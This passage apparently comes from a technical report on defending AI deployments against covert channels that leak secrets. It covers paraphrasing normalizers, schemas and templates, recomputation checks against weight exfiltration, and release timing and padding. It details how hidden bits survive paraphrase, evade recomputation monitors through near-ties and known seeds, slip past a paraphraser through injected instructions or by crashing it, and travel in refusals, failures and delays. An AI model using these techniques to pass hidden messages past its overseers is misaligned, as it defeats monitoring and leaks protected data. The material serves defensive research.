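The original model, without the fine-tuning, paraphrased 1,000 new summaries for each code, using two prompts. The mild prompt, adapted from one for mathematical reasoning, told the model to use a standard style, keep every detail and not shorten the text. The aggressive prompt told it to disrupt any hidden code in the formatting, word choice, sentence structure or Unicode characters while preserving the meaning. The last two columns of the table show how often the fine-tuned model still made the correct decision after paraphrasing.

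| Channel | English applicants | Welsh applicants | Mild prompt | Aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | headings in capitals | headings in lower case | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting | numbered lists | lists with dashes | 96% | 74% |
| Wording | "employment" | "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Wording | active sentences | passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning | only risks that the application covers | invented risk categories, such as missing credit history | 100% | 95% |
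| Meaning | education and occupation as strengths | the same facts as weaknesses | 100% | 100% |

The mild prompt removed only one of the six codes, the one based on active and passive sentences, even though each of the others depended on a single feature and had no error correction. The aggressive prompt worked much better against formatting and wording, but the headings and lists still leaked some information.

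If the two nationalities are equally common, an accuracy of 38% is no better for the defender than 62%, since the receiver could reverse the decisions.

Some of these codes can be removed without a language model. A printer that writes all headings in one style would close the first channel completely, and a table that maps "employment" to "job" would close the third. This is a reason to use a table even alongside a paraphraser. Metere recommends using only one of the two, because he expects regeneration to remove everything the table would. But he didn't measure his model-based rewriter, and the 84% for "employment" and "job" suggests that he is too optimistic.

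It is also hard to judge a paraphraser by how different its output looks. Anwar and colleagues measured the share of adjacent word pairs in each paraphrase that were new. Under the mild prompt, the share was about 42% for both the list code and the code based on active and passive sentences, yet the list code survived almost untouched and the other disappeared. The aggressive prompt replaced 83% of the word pairs in the summaries that hid a bit by presenting facts as strengths or weaknesses, but the bit remained perfectly readable.

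That last result follows from the paraphraser's instructions, since a paraphrase that preserves the meaning also preserves any message encoded in it. Zhou and May (2026) found something similar in *Conceptual Steganography*, where they encoded information in the pattern of steps in models' written reasoning. Across four model families, this encoding survived a strong paraphraser better than keyword-based codes did, although a paraphraser given the strategy could close much of the channel.

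The aggressive prompt also damaged some summaries. The original model compared 100 summaries per code with their paraphrases and flagged altered or missing content in 12 to 24% of them, depending on the code. The average was 16%, compared with 3% for the mild prompt. For example, $11,457 became "more than $11,000", 12 years became "a decade and a half", and "full-time" became "permanent". One paraphrase changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of the same amount.

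Such changes affected decisions. The researchers trained another model on summaries without any code and tested it on 2,000 more. Aggressive paraphrasing lowered its overall accuracy only from 69% to 66%, but made the model more likely to accept applicants. Accuracy rose from 71% to 74% for applicants it should accept and fell from 67% to 59% for those it should reject. The vaguer wording left out some bad news, such as high expenses, so more applicants looked creditworthy.

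The experiment may overstate or understate how hard real codes are to disrupt. The researchers taught the model its codes directly, and codes that emerge on their own during training may be less tidy and easier to disrupt. Loan summaries also give a writer more freedom than, say, mathematical working. But a real sender could combine several codes or add error correction. The same base model wrote the paraphrases and estimated the damage, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

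### Error correction against rewriting

Perry and colleagues compare paraphrasing text that contains a fragile token-by-token code to a censor decrypting messages and encrypting them again before passing them on. The visible message stays the same, but anything hidden in the randomness of the first encryption disappears. A sender who expects paraphrasing can use a sturdier code that spreads each hidden bit over many carriers.

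Suppose that rewriting flips each bit with probability 0.4, as it does when a paraphraser copies a fifth of the synonyms and picks the rest at random. What remains is

1 − H(0.4) = 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits per carrier

The simplest code repeats each bit. If the sender repeats it 101 times and the receiver takes a majority vote, the result is right about 98% of the time. Better codes can approach the theoretical minimum of about 34 carriers per bit. At that minimum, a 256-bit key takes about 8,800 carriers, or 440 answers with twenty synonyms each. A customer who can ask 1,000 questions a day could collect them using less than half of one day's quota.

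By the same formula, a paraphraser must flip almost 47% of the synonym choices to keep an answer with twenty of them within the budget of 0.064 bits. That means copying no more than about one in fifteen of the original choices and picking the rest at random.

Perry and colleagues built a more robust code by encoding each bit in the meaning of a whole message. Software turns the message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that changes little when only the wording changes. It then calculates one bit from those numbers. The sender generates different messages until one gives the right bit. In two tests with 1,000 messages each, paraphrasing changed the bit in 8 to 23% of cases, depending on the test and on how the software calculated the bit. At those rates, a message carries 0.22 to 0.58 bits, so a 256-bit key needs roughly 440 to 1,150 messages. Generating the text cost less than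 one cent per hidden byte.

Their other scheme, which hid bits by shifting the probabilities of individual tokens, was far more fragile. Recovery of the hidden bits fell quickly once paraphrasing affected more than 5% of the text. Paraphrasing therefore disrupted the code in the wording but left the code in the meaning mostly intact. More generally, Mathew and colleagues, whom Dimgba and Williams cite, showed that schemes trained against a paraphraser can survive it.

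### What rewriting costs

How much paraphrasing lowers quality depends on the kind of text. When Roger and Greenblatt paraphrased answers with no hidden message, GPT-4's ratings fell by 8% for answers to the general instructions but very little for answers to the mathematical problems. They expect larger losses in poetry or in edits meant to make a text clearer, where the exact wording matters most.

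A paraphraser can also change facts without making the text look worse. In one example, an answer to a question about playing cards gave the product of 1/52 and 1/4 as 1/20. The paraphrase corrected the product to 1/208, but multiplying the two fractions was the wrong method, and the correct probability is 1/52. The paraphrase therefore removed an arithmetic error that could have alerted a reader to the faulty reasoning.

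Paraphrasing can also easily lose hedges. For example, it might change "Yellow leaves usually mean too much water" to "Yellow leaves mean too much water", which is wrong more often. A normalizer can check that numbers, names, negations and words such as "usually" are unchanged, and reject a paraphrase that fails. But the sender can still use whatever the check protects, so a paraphraser that must keep every name must also keep NNOLMH.

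The normalizer should not paraphrase some passages, such as quotations. A reworded quotation is no longer a quotation, so the normalizer should set quotations aside and put them back afterwards. If the original document is available, software can compare the quotation with it character by character, so the sender cannot hide information in small changes to the quoted words. The sender can still hide information in the choice of what to quote.

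Legal text needs the same protection, since "shall" and "may" create different duties and a contract may define "employee" in a way that doesn't cover "worker". A company can keep approved versions of its standard clauses and insert them unchanged. For individually drafted terms, it must either accept some capacity for hidden messages or have a lawyer review the paraphrase.

In program code, two consecutive function calls may work equally well in either order, so their order can carry one bit of hidden information. Roger and Greenblatt point out that a paraphraser may need to analyze the whole program to determine whether the calls can be swapped. A mistake breaks the program. They suggest coding standards that leave fewer such choices open. A formatter can normalize the layout, but a general paraphraser shouldn't change the code.

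#### Watermarks

Some developers mark their models' text with a provenance watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of tokens that later shows that a machine wrote it. A normalizer can't distinguish this pattern from any other hidden message. Paraphrasing weakens the watermark, but Dimgba and Williams cite evidence that it can remain detectable after a person or a model has paraphrased the text, provided the text is long enough. Its survival is another sign that paraphrasing doesn't reliably remove hidden signals, although a watermark needs to convey only that it is present, which takes far less capacity than a key.

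A company that wants both paraphrasing and watermarking can have the paraphraser add the watermark, using a key that the original model has no access to. The watermark pattern should be the same for all answers, since a watermark that can carry a variable message would create a new covert channel.

#### Price and delay

A second model has to read the whole answer and write it again. Roger and Greenblatt calculated that using GPT-3.5 Turbo to paraphrase GPT-4 would have added only 5% to the price in October 2023, because the weaker model was much cheaper. The delay was a bigger problem, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was only about twice as fast as GPT-4, so paraphrasing would have made the whole process take 50% longer. These figures depend on the two models, so a company would need to measure them for its own pair.

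The wait may feel longer to a customer than the given figure. An assistant normally displays its answer as it writes, but a paraphraser that works on complete answers can't start until the answer is finished. Paraphrasing one paragraph at a time shortens the wait, but it gives the paraphraser less context and prevents it from moving material between paragraphs.

#### Instructions hidden in the answer

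A sender could include a line in the answer asking the paraphraser to leave the next paragraph exactly as it is. If the paraphraser complied, every hidden bit in that paragraph would get through. Metere's rewriter uses a fixed prompt that marks the answer as data and tells the model not to follow any instructions in it. He notes that this makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out, and he gives the remaining risk as one reason to leave the model-based rewriter off by default and rely on the table.

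A simpler way to get around his version is to overload or crash the paraphraser. When the model is unavailable, the system sends the original text unchanged, so that a fault doesn't stop all communication. Falling back on the table would be safer, because the message would still go out and the most obvious wording choices would still be standardized.

### Whether paraphrased reasoning stays useful

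Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A developer may want to paraphrase that reasoning before the model continues or another model reads it, but this only makes sense if the paraphrase still helps the model that uses it.

Evidence from mathematics suggests that rewording a model's reasoning does little harm to its quality. Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, paraphrase GPT-4's solutions to the AQUA-RAT problems. The paraphrases kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 Turbo's own solutions. They also beat solutions that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote from scratch after seeing GPT-4's final answer, so they must have preserved something from the reasoning itself. However, the scores were GPT-4's ratings of how good the reasoning looked, and they ignored whether the final answer was correct. A more direct test by Lanham and colleagues found that the exact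 phrasing of the reasoning made little difference when models of that time solved problems in mathematics and logic.

Fabien Roger, by then at Anthropic, later developed a test that Anwar and colleagues describe. It paraphrases a trained model's reasoning, then trains one copy of an earlier version of the model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. If both copies perform equally well, the exact wording apparently wasn't needed. Anthropic used this test on Claude Opus 4.6 to look for encoded reasoning.

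Anwar and colleagues consider the result ambiguous either way. If both copies perform equally well, there may have been no code, or the code may have survived paraphrasing and both copies learned it. If the copy trained on paraphrases performs worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code, or it may have removed ordinary facts, as the aggressive prompt did with the loan summaries. Their experiments make both explanations plausible, so the test is better evidence of whether paraphrased reasoning is still useful than of whether the original reasoning contained a hidden message.

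They also showed that a paraphraser can learn to make coded reasoning readable. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to paraphrase the reasoning from their coin-flip experiment, which used codewords for heads and tails. They rewarded it when a reader without the code could use the text almost as well as the original model, and penalized it when the original model's answer changed. After training, the reader did much better, and the original model did as well as before. A paraphraser trained only to help with the task and keep the answer unchanged didn't have this effect.

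This kind of paraphraser works for someone monitoring a model's reasoning, but not for a company protecting a key, because it can pass on the key in plain words.

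## Restricting the choices that rewriting leaves

A paraphraser can change every sentence of an answer and still leave a hidden message in it, because the message may lie in what the answer says. The argument runs as follows:

1. Several answers with different meanings are acceptable, and the sender can choose among them.
2. The receiver can tell those meanings apart.
3. A rewriter that preserves meaning turns answers with different meanings into different texts.
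4. If different answers always produce different texts, the receiver can work back from the text to the answer.

The receiver therefore learns which answer the sender chose, and every bit in that choice survives. Real paraphrasers lose some bits because they don't preserve meaning perfectly, as with the rounded figures in the loan summaries. But these losses also mislead honest readers, and a sender can make up for them with error correction. To close the channel deliberately, a defender has to leave the sender fewer acceptable answers, which will rule out some good ones.

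According to *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026), if the rules permit M different answers, about log₂ M bits get through, however strict the format rules are.

Suppose the tomato answer recommends three companion plants from a list of ten that are all equally good. If the plants can appear in any order, there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possibilities, which can carry log₂ 720 = 9.5 bits. Always listing them alphabetically makes the answer no less useful to the customer and reduces the possibilities to 120, but these still carry 6.9 bits, nearly three quarters of the original capacity. Nineteen sorted answers can therefore carry the 128-bit key. Experiments in 2026 by Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Hand and Brain*, and by Zhou and May confirmed that channels of this kind survive ordinary paraphrasing and shrink when the defender knows what to normalize.

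### Rules that take choices away

If the ten plants are equally good, software rather than the model can choose among them. Always taking the first three alphabetically leaves no hidden bits but gives every customer the same advice. Tailor's protocol breaks ties with public random numbers, so the advice can vary without the sender controlling it. The numbers must be fixed before the model writes anything, or the sender could keep requesting new ones until the rule picks plants that encode its message.

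The list of ten must also come from a source other than the model. A model that decides which plants suit a customer can shorten the list to the three that spell its message. A fixed list prevents this, but a customer with a shady garden may then get a recommendation for a sun-loving plant.

Other rules remove more bits and cost more. The figures below are for the tomato answer, with its roughly 300 bits of token choices.

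| Rule | Bits that remain per answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the plants | 6.9 of the 9.5 in the choice of plants | none, unless the order matters |
| Let software pick the plants | 0 of the 9.5 | advice fits the individual customer less well |
| Cap the answer at 50 tokens | about 58 | less detail and fewer warnings |
| Use one of 8 templates, with a slot for one of 4 watering intervals | 5 | unusual questions get a poor answer |
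| Use one of 8 fixed answers | 3 | nothing varies with the customer's situation |

Templates and fixed answers work because the defender doesn't have to understand the model. Nobody can list everything a language model might write, but *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) explains that a program at the boundary can convert whatever the model writes into one value from a fixed set. The earlier limit of log₂ N bits then holds with a small N, even if an attacker controls the prompt.

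*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building this into an operating system for agents. Agents can send only structured messages to the outside world, not raw bytes, and a gateway checks every field against a schema that defines the fields and the values they may hold. Any field containing a block of data must match a digest (a short fingerprint of its contents) declared for it. This check limits the leak only if someone other than the sender chose the data.

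The checks in Tailor's strictest version require a cryptographic proof for every message, which takes a median of 27.5 seconds. If the system proves only a sample of messages, the others take about a third of a millisecond. Under the strict rules, the decoders that Tailor tested did no better than guessing. They did better in a broader set of tests, especially on planning and tool use, where many different plans are acceptable.

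Schemas should restrict the model's output but not its reasoning. When Zhou and May tested three models without written reasoning, accuracy fell by 20 to 33 percentage points on hard science questions and by 28 to 43 points on math problems. A company can avoid this loss by letting the model reason freely inside the system and releasing only the final fields.

#### Length and number of answers

A cap on length limits how much an answer can carry through any channel, including channels the defender hasn't thought of. Some evidence suggests that it also reduces accidental leaks. Holtzman (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a story. A second model then had to pick the secret from two candidates. It was right up to 79% of the time, although the word never appeared in the story. If both kinds of error are equally common, the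 story leaked 0.26 bits, about four times the budget of 0.064 bits per answer. Short jokes leaked nothing, but their length may have had little to do with this, because the models mostly told one of a few stock jokes whatever the secret was. A deliberate sender could still encode bits in the choice of joke.

The length of an answer can also reveal a secret. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that length was the strongest leak for GPT-5.4, one of the six models it studied, once the researchers had set aside the digits in the text. A cap reduces the number of possible lengths, but making all answers equally long requires padding.

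The last rule limits how many answers one person can collect. Tailor proves that the total leak can't exceed the sum of the limits for the individual messages, even if the sender adapts each message to the previous ones. A company can therefore keep a running total of these limits and stop answering when the total reaches a set maximum. This also limits leaks through encodings that nobody has identified, as Metere notes of his own version of such a ledger. The drawback is that customers with many honest questions can also reach the maximum.

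### A support ticket in four fields

Suppose a customer reports a leaking watering timer, and the assistant writes a ticket for an outside repair firm where the accomplice works. At the average entropy Gaure and colleagues measured, a 150-token free-text ticket can carry about 170 bits, which is more than the whole key.

The company replaces the text with four fields: the product (12 values), the fault (8), the urgency (3) and the next step (4). That allows 12 × 8 × 3 × 4 = 1,152 possible tickets. The company can then remove choices the model doesn't need to make. The order record already shows which product the customer bought. A rule can set the urgency from the fault, so that a leak near a power socket is always urgent. Most next steps make no sense for most faults, so the schema can allow only two per fault.

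The table counts sending no ticket as one more possible output. The last column applies the earlier budget of 64 bits a day.

| Ticket | Possible tickets | Bits | Tickets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| free text | too many to count | about 170 | 0 |
| four fields, all chosen by the model | 1,152 | 10.2 | 6 |
| product taken from the order record | 96 | 6.6 | 9 |
| urgency set by a rule | 32 | 5.0 | 12 |
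| two next steps per fault | 16 | 4.1 | 15 |

The final ticket still has four fields, but the model chooses only the fault and one of two next steps. A sender trying to avoid detection can hide fewer bits than those choices allow, because someone at the repair firm might notice a ticket that describes a leak as a flat battery.

The repair firm doesn't learn anything the fields can't express, such as that the timer leaks only at night. Software can attach the customer's own message unchanged without adding any hidden bits, because the assistant has no influence over it. A comment field for the assistant would remove most of the protection, because a 22-character identifier in it could hold the whole key.

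### Recomputing an answer

Some answers have to stay in free prose. For these, a defender can make token selection deterministic and then check it, which prevents tampered serving software from choosing the tokens.

A model gives each candidate token a score. In a common sampling method, the software adds a random number to each score and writes the token with the highest total. If "water" scores 2.0 and "soak" 1.4, and their random numbers are 0.3 and 1.2, the totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the software must write "soak". The random numbers are generated from a seed, a starting value that gives the same sequence each time it is used. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore work out the correct token. Alternatively, the software can leave out the random numbers and always write the token with the highest score.

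Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, built a check on this principle to stop a compromised server from smuggling out a model's weights. A log that the server can't alter records every prompt, answer and seed, and an isolated machine checks a random sample of them. For each one, it processes the prompt and the finished answer in one pass and calculates which token should have come next at each position. This is typically three to five times as fast as generating the answer again, and a wrong token at one position doesn't affect the comparison at the others.

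The sender must not control the seed. Otherwise, tampered software could try thousands of seeds, keep an answer that contains the right bits, and still pass the check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable way to generate random numbers, though it uses the method for network packet headers. Two parties each commit to a number before either reveals theirs, and the system combines the two numbers, so neither party can control the result.

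### How numerical noise leaves a gap

Even an honest server doesn't always reproduce its own output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test that ran the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different answers.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The token scores for one customer's answer therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is, which can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that batch size alone changed 0.32 to 0.59% of tokens in two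 Llama models, or about one token in an answer as long as the one about tomatoes.

A check has to tolerate such near-ties, and a sender can hide bits in them. Rinberg and colleagues counted the tokens that their check would accept at each position. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited the leak to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, while wrongly flagging 0.01% of honest tokens. They calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one day.

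A key gets much less protection. Cankaya and colleagues convert the 0.5% into roughly 0.1 bits per token, or 26 bits for the tomato answer, so five such answers could carry the 128-bit key. The 200-fold slowdown is relative to a sender who can use any token in the vocabulary. A sender who sticks to natural prose could send only about 1.15 bits per token without the check, so the check slows that sender about twelvefold. The true leak may be lower, because 0.1 bits is an upper limit. About 2% of tokens in the experiments were near-ties, and if each offers two choices and the receiver doesn't know the seed, the limit falls to around 0.02 bits per token, or 5 bits for the tomato answer.

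#### Adding up weak evidence

At an error rate of 0.01% per token, about one honest tomato answer in 40 would contain a wrongly flagged token. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that raising an alarm at the first flagged token caused false alarms in nearly every run of 250 honest responses. Their method instead keeps a score across responses. The score starts at 1 and rises when tokens differ from the recomputed ones more often than they did in trusted operation, and the method considers separately the differences that aren't near-ties. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm stays below 1% no matter how long the monitor runs, provided the model, the hardware and the mix of prompts don't change.

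They tested it against a sender who doesn't know the seed and one who does. A sender who knows the seed can work out which tokens are nearly tied and hide bits only there. The last column gives results for the highest rate they tried.

| Model | Honest tokens that differ | Honest responses with a difference | Responses until alarm, sender without seed (median) | Runs caught within 250 responses, sender with seed |
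|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% | 6 | 100% at 0.036 bits per token |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% | 10 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 9 | 100% at 0.047 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% | 14 | 0% at 0.030 |

The monitor raised no false alarms in these tests, and it caught the sender without the seed every time. But that sender was transmitting 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, so when the alarm went off, about 130 bits had left the model that was caught fastest, and several hundred had left the others. The sender with the seed could get more than 2,000 bits out of Qwen3-30B-A3B in 250 responses without being detected. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method can slow the theft of a whole model but doesn't protect small secrets. Their receivers needed the probabilities of the most likely candidate tokens, which some commercial services don't provide.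 Withholding these probabilities is a simple precaution, although a slower code could work without them.

To stop a key from leaking, the check has to take place before the answer is sent. Rinberg and colleagues suggest holding back answers that fail and generating them again. A stricter gate would replace any token that differs from the trusted machine's result with the trusted machine's token, and make the server continue from there. The receiver would then see only the trusted machine's tokens, even where two candidates were nearly tied. The company would have to check every answer instead of a sample, and customers would wait longer.

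#### Removing the noise

If inference were exactly reproducible, any difference would reveal a fault or tampering, and near-ties would no longer be useful to a sender. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by making the order of additions independent of batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the first version reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, later cut the loss to about 34%. The slowdown can also affect customers who don't need reproducible answers. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that throughput for a whole batch fell by 56% when one of its eleven requests needed them. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads each computation to control its size, and achieved 15 to 324% more throughput than the batch-independent method.

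A "deterministic" setting doesn't guarantee exact results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested such modes in SGLang and vLLM while varying the batch, how the software split up prompts, and its reuse of earlier computation. With the model Gemma3-4B, all four configurations gave different token scores under every kind of variation. Their own program, which comes with a machine-checked proof, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic modes, but more slowly than vLLM's ordinary modes. Such guarantees hold for one fixed setup, so a company that uses several types of chip still has to allow for some noise.

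Cryptographic proofs can show that a server did its calculations correctly without anyone repeating them. They are useful to a checker who doesn't have the model's weights, but they are still far too slow for a chatbot. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), proving only a sample of the steps in a single run of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters took about 13.9 hours.

### Senders that recomputation misses

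Recomputation compares an answer with what the model should have written, so it cannot detect a hidden message if someone has trained the encoding into the model's weights. Suppose such a model picks companion plants according to bits of the key. The trusted machine runs the same weights on the same prompt with the same seed, so it picks the same plants, and every token matches. Rinberg and colleagues state that their scheme offers no defence when a model leaks as part of its intended behaviour.

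The check also misses an honest model that follows an attacker's instructions, because those instructions are in the recorded prompt and the trusted machine follows them too. Only tampered serving software produces a mismatch. Perfect reproducibility doesn't change this, and it helps a sender hidden in the model's weights by removing random variation that might have garbled the message.

The defender can also get some evidence by rerunning the prompt with the same seed but a random key in place of the real one, then comparing the two answers. If they are identical, the accomplice can't learn from the answer which of the two keys the company uses. If they differ, the reason may be harmless, since any change to a prompt can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. The test also doesn't work for answers that legitimately depend on the key.

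### Answering or staying silent

An assistant with only one permitted answer to each question can still choose between giving it and refusing. Each choice carries one bit, so 128 questions are enough to leak the 128-bit key. Replacing refusals with a polite standard reply does not close this channel, because the accomplice can tell that reply from an answer.

The company can make refusals rare. If it allows at most seven refusals among 1,000 questions a day, the sender can still convey up to 57 bits by choosing which questions to refuse. Allowing an eighth refusal would raise this to 64.4 bits, just over the daily budget of 64. But seven refusals already use most of the budget, and the company has to decide what happens when an eighth customer asks for something dangerous.

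A sender can also hide data in technical failures. Cankaya and colleagues point out that a server streaming up to 8,000 tokens can encode up to 13 bits per failure by choosing where to break off. They estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips has about 96 genuine hardware failures a day, so a sender who imitated that rate could leak roughly 1,000 bits a day. Releasing only complete answers would reduce the leak to one bit per failure, because the recipient would see only whether an answer arrived. Cankaya and colleagues also suggest inserting fake failures that look like real ones. The added noise slows the leak but doesn't stop it, and some customers lose sound answers.

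## Releasing output at a fixed rate and size

Two answers with identical text can still carry different messages if one arrives after two seconds and the other after three. To close this channel, the normalizer has to control when it sends text and how much it sends at a time. It can do this without analyzing what the text means, but it has to delay some of the text, so the main drawback for customers is a longer wait.

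The accomplice may be the customer, who watches the text arrive, or an eavesdropper on the network, who sees only encrypted packets. Encryption hides the words but not when each packet is sent or how large it is. An encrypted message is as long as the original plus a small constant, as McDonald and Bar Or explain in *Whisper Leak* (2025).

### What can vary, and who controls it

Most assistants stream their answers, sending each piece of text as soon as the model writes it. This gives the sender of a hidden message several features to vary.

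| Feature | What tampered serving software can do | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| delay before the first text | hold the text back | reason for longer first |
| gaps between pieces | hold any piece back | write text that is easier or harder to predict |
| size of each piece | add padding or split the text differently | choose longer or shorter words |
| total length | add padding | write more |
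| intervals between tool calls | hold a call back | do more work between calls |

The model's control over timing is much coarser than the software's. At 50 tokens per second, 50 extra tokens of reasoning delay the answer by one second.

The model influences the gaps through speculative decoding, in which the server drafts several tokens with little compute and has the model check them together. The server keeps the drafted tokens that come before the first wrong one, so predictable text arrives in larger bursts. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) used the resulting packet times and sizes to predict private attributes in medical and financial applications, with 71–92% accuracy on an open-source server and 50–90% on ChatGPT. Those signals were unintentional, and a model trained to vary how predictable its sentences are could presumably send clearer ones.

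An agent can also signal to the operator of a website by varying the time between its requests. The operating system that Zhao and colleagues propose collects outgoing requests and releases them in fixed time windows. The agent can still choose whether to make a request in a given window. With ten-second windows and at most one request in each, that choice carries up to 0.1 bits per second, or 8,640 bits a day. The company would therefore also have to limit the number of requests.

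### How much a delay can carry

Suppose a server produces 50 tokens per second and sends them in pieces of five, one every 0.1 seconds. Tampered software can send each piece on time or hold it for another 0.1 seconds, so every gap lasts either 0.1 or 0.2 seconds. If nothing disturbs the gaps, they form what Shannon called a discrete noiseless channel, and its capacity can be calculated by counting the possible sequences of gaps.

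Let N(t) be the number of different sequences of gaps that fill t seconds. Every sequence ends with either a short gap or a long one, so

N(t) = N(t − 0.1) + N(t − 0.2)

This is the rule behind the Fibonacci numbers. In the long run, every additional 0.1 seconds multiplies the number of sequences by 1.618, which gives a capacity of

C = log₂(1.618) / 0.1 ≈ 6.9 bits per second

At that rate, a 256-bit key takes 37 seconds. A sender who used both gaps equally often would average 0.15 seconds per bit, or only 6.7 bits per second. The best code uses the short gap 62% of the time because that gap takes less time to send. A 500-token answer has 100 pieces and can carry about 96 bits this way, so three such answers are enough for the key.

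A sender can use more than two delays. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) showed that allowing every multiple of the shortest delay raises the capacity by almost half, here to 10 bits per second. If the receiver's clock is precise enough to distinguish gaps of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 seconds and so on, the capacity rises to 26 bits per second, and sending the key takes ten seconds.

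Real networks disturb the gaps between packets, but not enough to prevent this. *Network Covert Timing Channels* (2009) cites a 2004 experiment in which Cabuk, Brodley and Shields sent 16.67 bits per second in the timing of internet packets, with a 2% error rate. If 0s and 1s were misread equally often, about 14 bits per second would remain after error correction. The same presentation describes a channel five times as fast, and another whose timing no practical test could distinguish from a certain kind of normal traffic. A defender therefore can't rely on detecting such a channel.

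### Random delays, rounding and batching

The simplest defence adds a random delay to each message. But if the delay is equally likely to be anything from zero to one second, a sender can defeat it by either sending a message immediately or holding it for one second, since only held messages arrive after the first second. Kang and Moskowitz rejected such uniform delays for this reason and chose exponential ones, which have no upper limit.

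Exponentially distributed random delays make every message somewhat ambiguous, but a sender can still pass information through timing. Suppose the delays average one second, and the sender holds a message for three seconds to send a 1 and doesn't hold it to send a 0. The random delay on a 0 exceeds three seconds only 5% of the time, so the accomplice usually reads the bit correctly and gets about 0.86 bits per message. Honest customers wait an extra second on average, and a sender who needs more certainty can hold messages for longer.

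With rounding, the normalizer releases text only at set times, such as every full second. This removes all timing differences within a second, but the sender can still choose which second to use. In a stream, sending or skipping a piece at each release time carries up to one bit, so the 256-bit key can leak in a little over four minutes. The sender can leak more bits by varying the amount of text per release, if that is allowed.

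Rounding can also amplify a small delay. A piece ready after 0.99 seconds leaves at 1 second, but one ready after 1.01 seconds leaves at 2, so a shift of 20 milliseconds becomes a full second. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, raise this objection to a proposal for rounding the time to an answer's first token, because an attacker can time a request to land near a rounding boundary.

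Batching sends several tokens together, which leaves fewer gaps that can carry a hidden signal. The server in the example already sends five tokens at a time, and its gaps can carry 6.9 bits per second or more. Larger batches reduce the capacity less than proportionally, because each remaining gap can take more distinguishable lengths. With a clock precise to 0.01 seconds, increasing the batch from five tokens to 50 reduces the capacity from 26 bits per second to 4.9, about a fifth of the original rather than a tenth.

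### Padding to a few sizes

Padding helps only against an eavesdropper, since a customer who reads the answer can count its words. If answers have 512 possible lengths, a sender can encode up to 9 bits in an answer's total size. Padding each answer up to the next of four sizes (64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens) reduces this to 2 bits, and an answer longer than 64 tokens less than doubles in size. Padding every answer to 512 tokens reduces this to zero but makes a 100-token answer five times as large. Random padding has the same weakness as random delays, because a sender can use differences in length too large for the padding to hide.

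The pieces must also be equal in size. The normalizer can cut the text after a fixed number of bytes instead of a fixed number of tokens, so that only the last piece needs padding. It must also discard the metadata that serving software attaches to each token. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from DeepSeek's API, which sent 264 bytes of other data with each token. Even though the tokens were batched, an observer could work out that an encrypted packet of 804 bytes contained three tokens totaling 12 characters.

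### Releasing text on a schedule

Fixed-rate release combines these ideas by sending pieces of equal size at preset times. If the model hasn't produced enough text for the next piece, the normalizer sends filler of the same size. An eavesdropper then sees the same traffic whatever the model does, provided every stream lasts the same amount of time.

Filler doesn't protect against an accomplice who receives the answer, because the customer's device has to separate the filler from the text. With ten pieces per second, tampered software could choose text or filler for each piece and so send up to 10 bits per second. That is more than the 6.9 bits per second it could send using two delays with no defence.

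For this kind of accomplice, the normalizer should build up a reserve of text before it starts sending and use no filler. The stream's timing reveals nothing while the reserve lasts. If the reserve runs out and a piece isn't ready, the accomplice learns which one. If the normalizer ends the answer there, a 100-piece answer has 101 possible outcomes (any one piece missing, or none), so the leak is at most 6.7 bits. If it instead skips the late piece's turn and carries on, the sender can cause more gaps, and allowing up to ten per answer raises the maximum leak to 44 bits.

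The strictest schedule releases the whole answer at a deadline, for example 15 seconds after the request. The accomplice then learns only whether the answer was ready. If the normalizer cancels late answers, a sender can convey the same bit by answering late as by staying silent, so late answers count towards the allowance of seven refusals per 1,000 questions calculated earlier. Moving a late answer to a second deadline is better for the customer, but it gives the sender another outcome to choose from.

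The schedule must not depend on anything the sender controls. It can depend on the request, so a customer who wants a short answer could choose a five-second deadline. If the model chose between five and fifteen seconds, it could send a bit with each choice.

### The Pump

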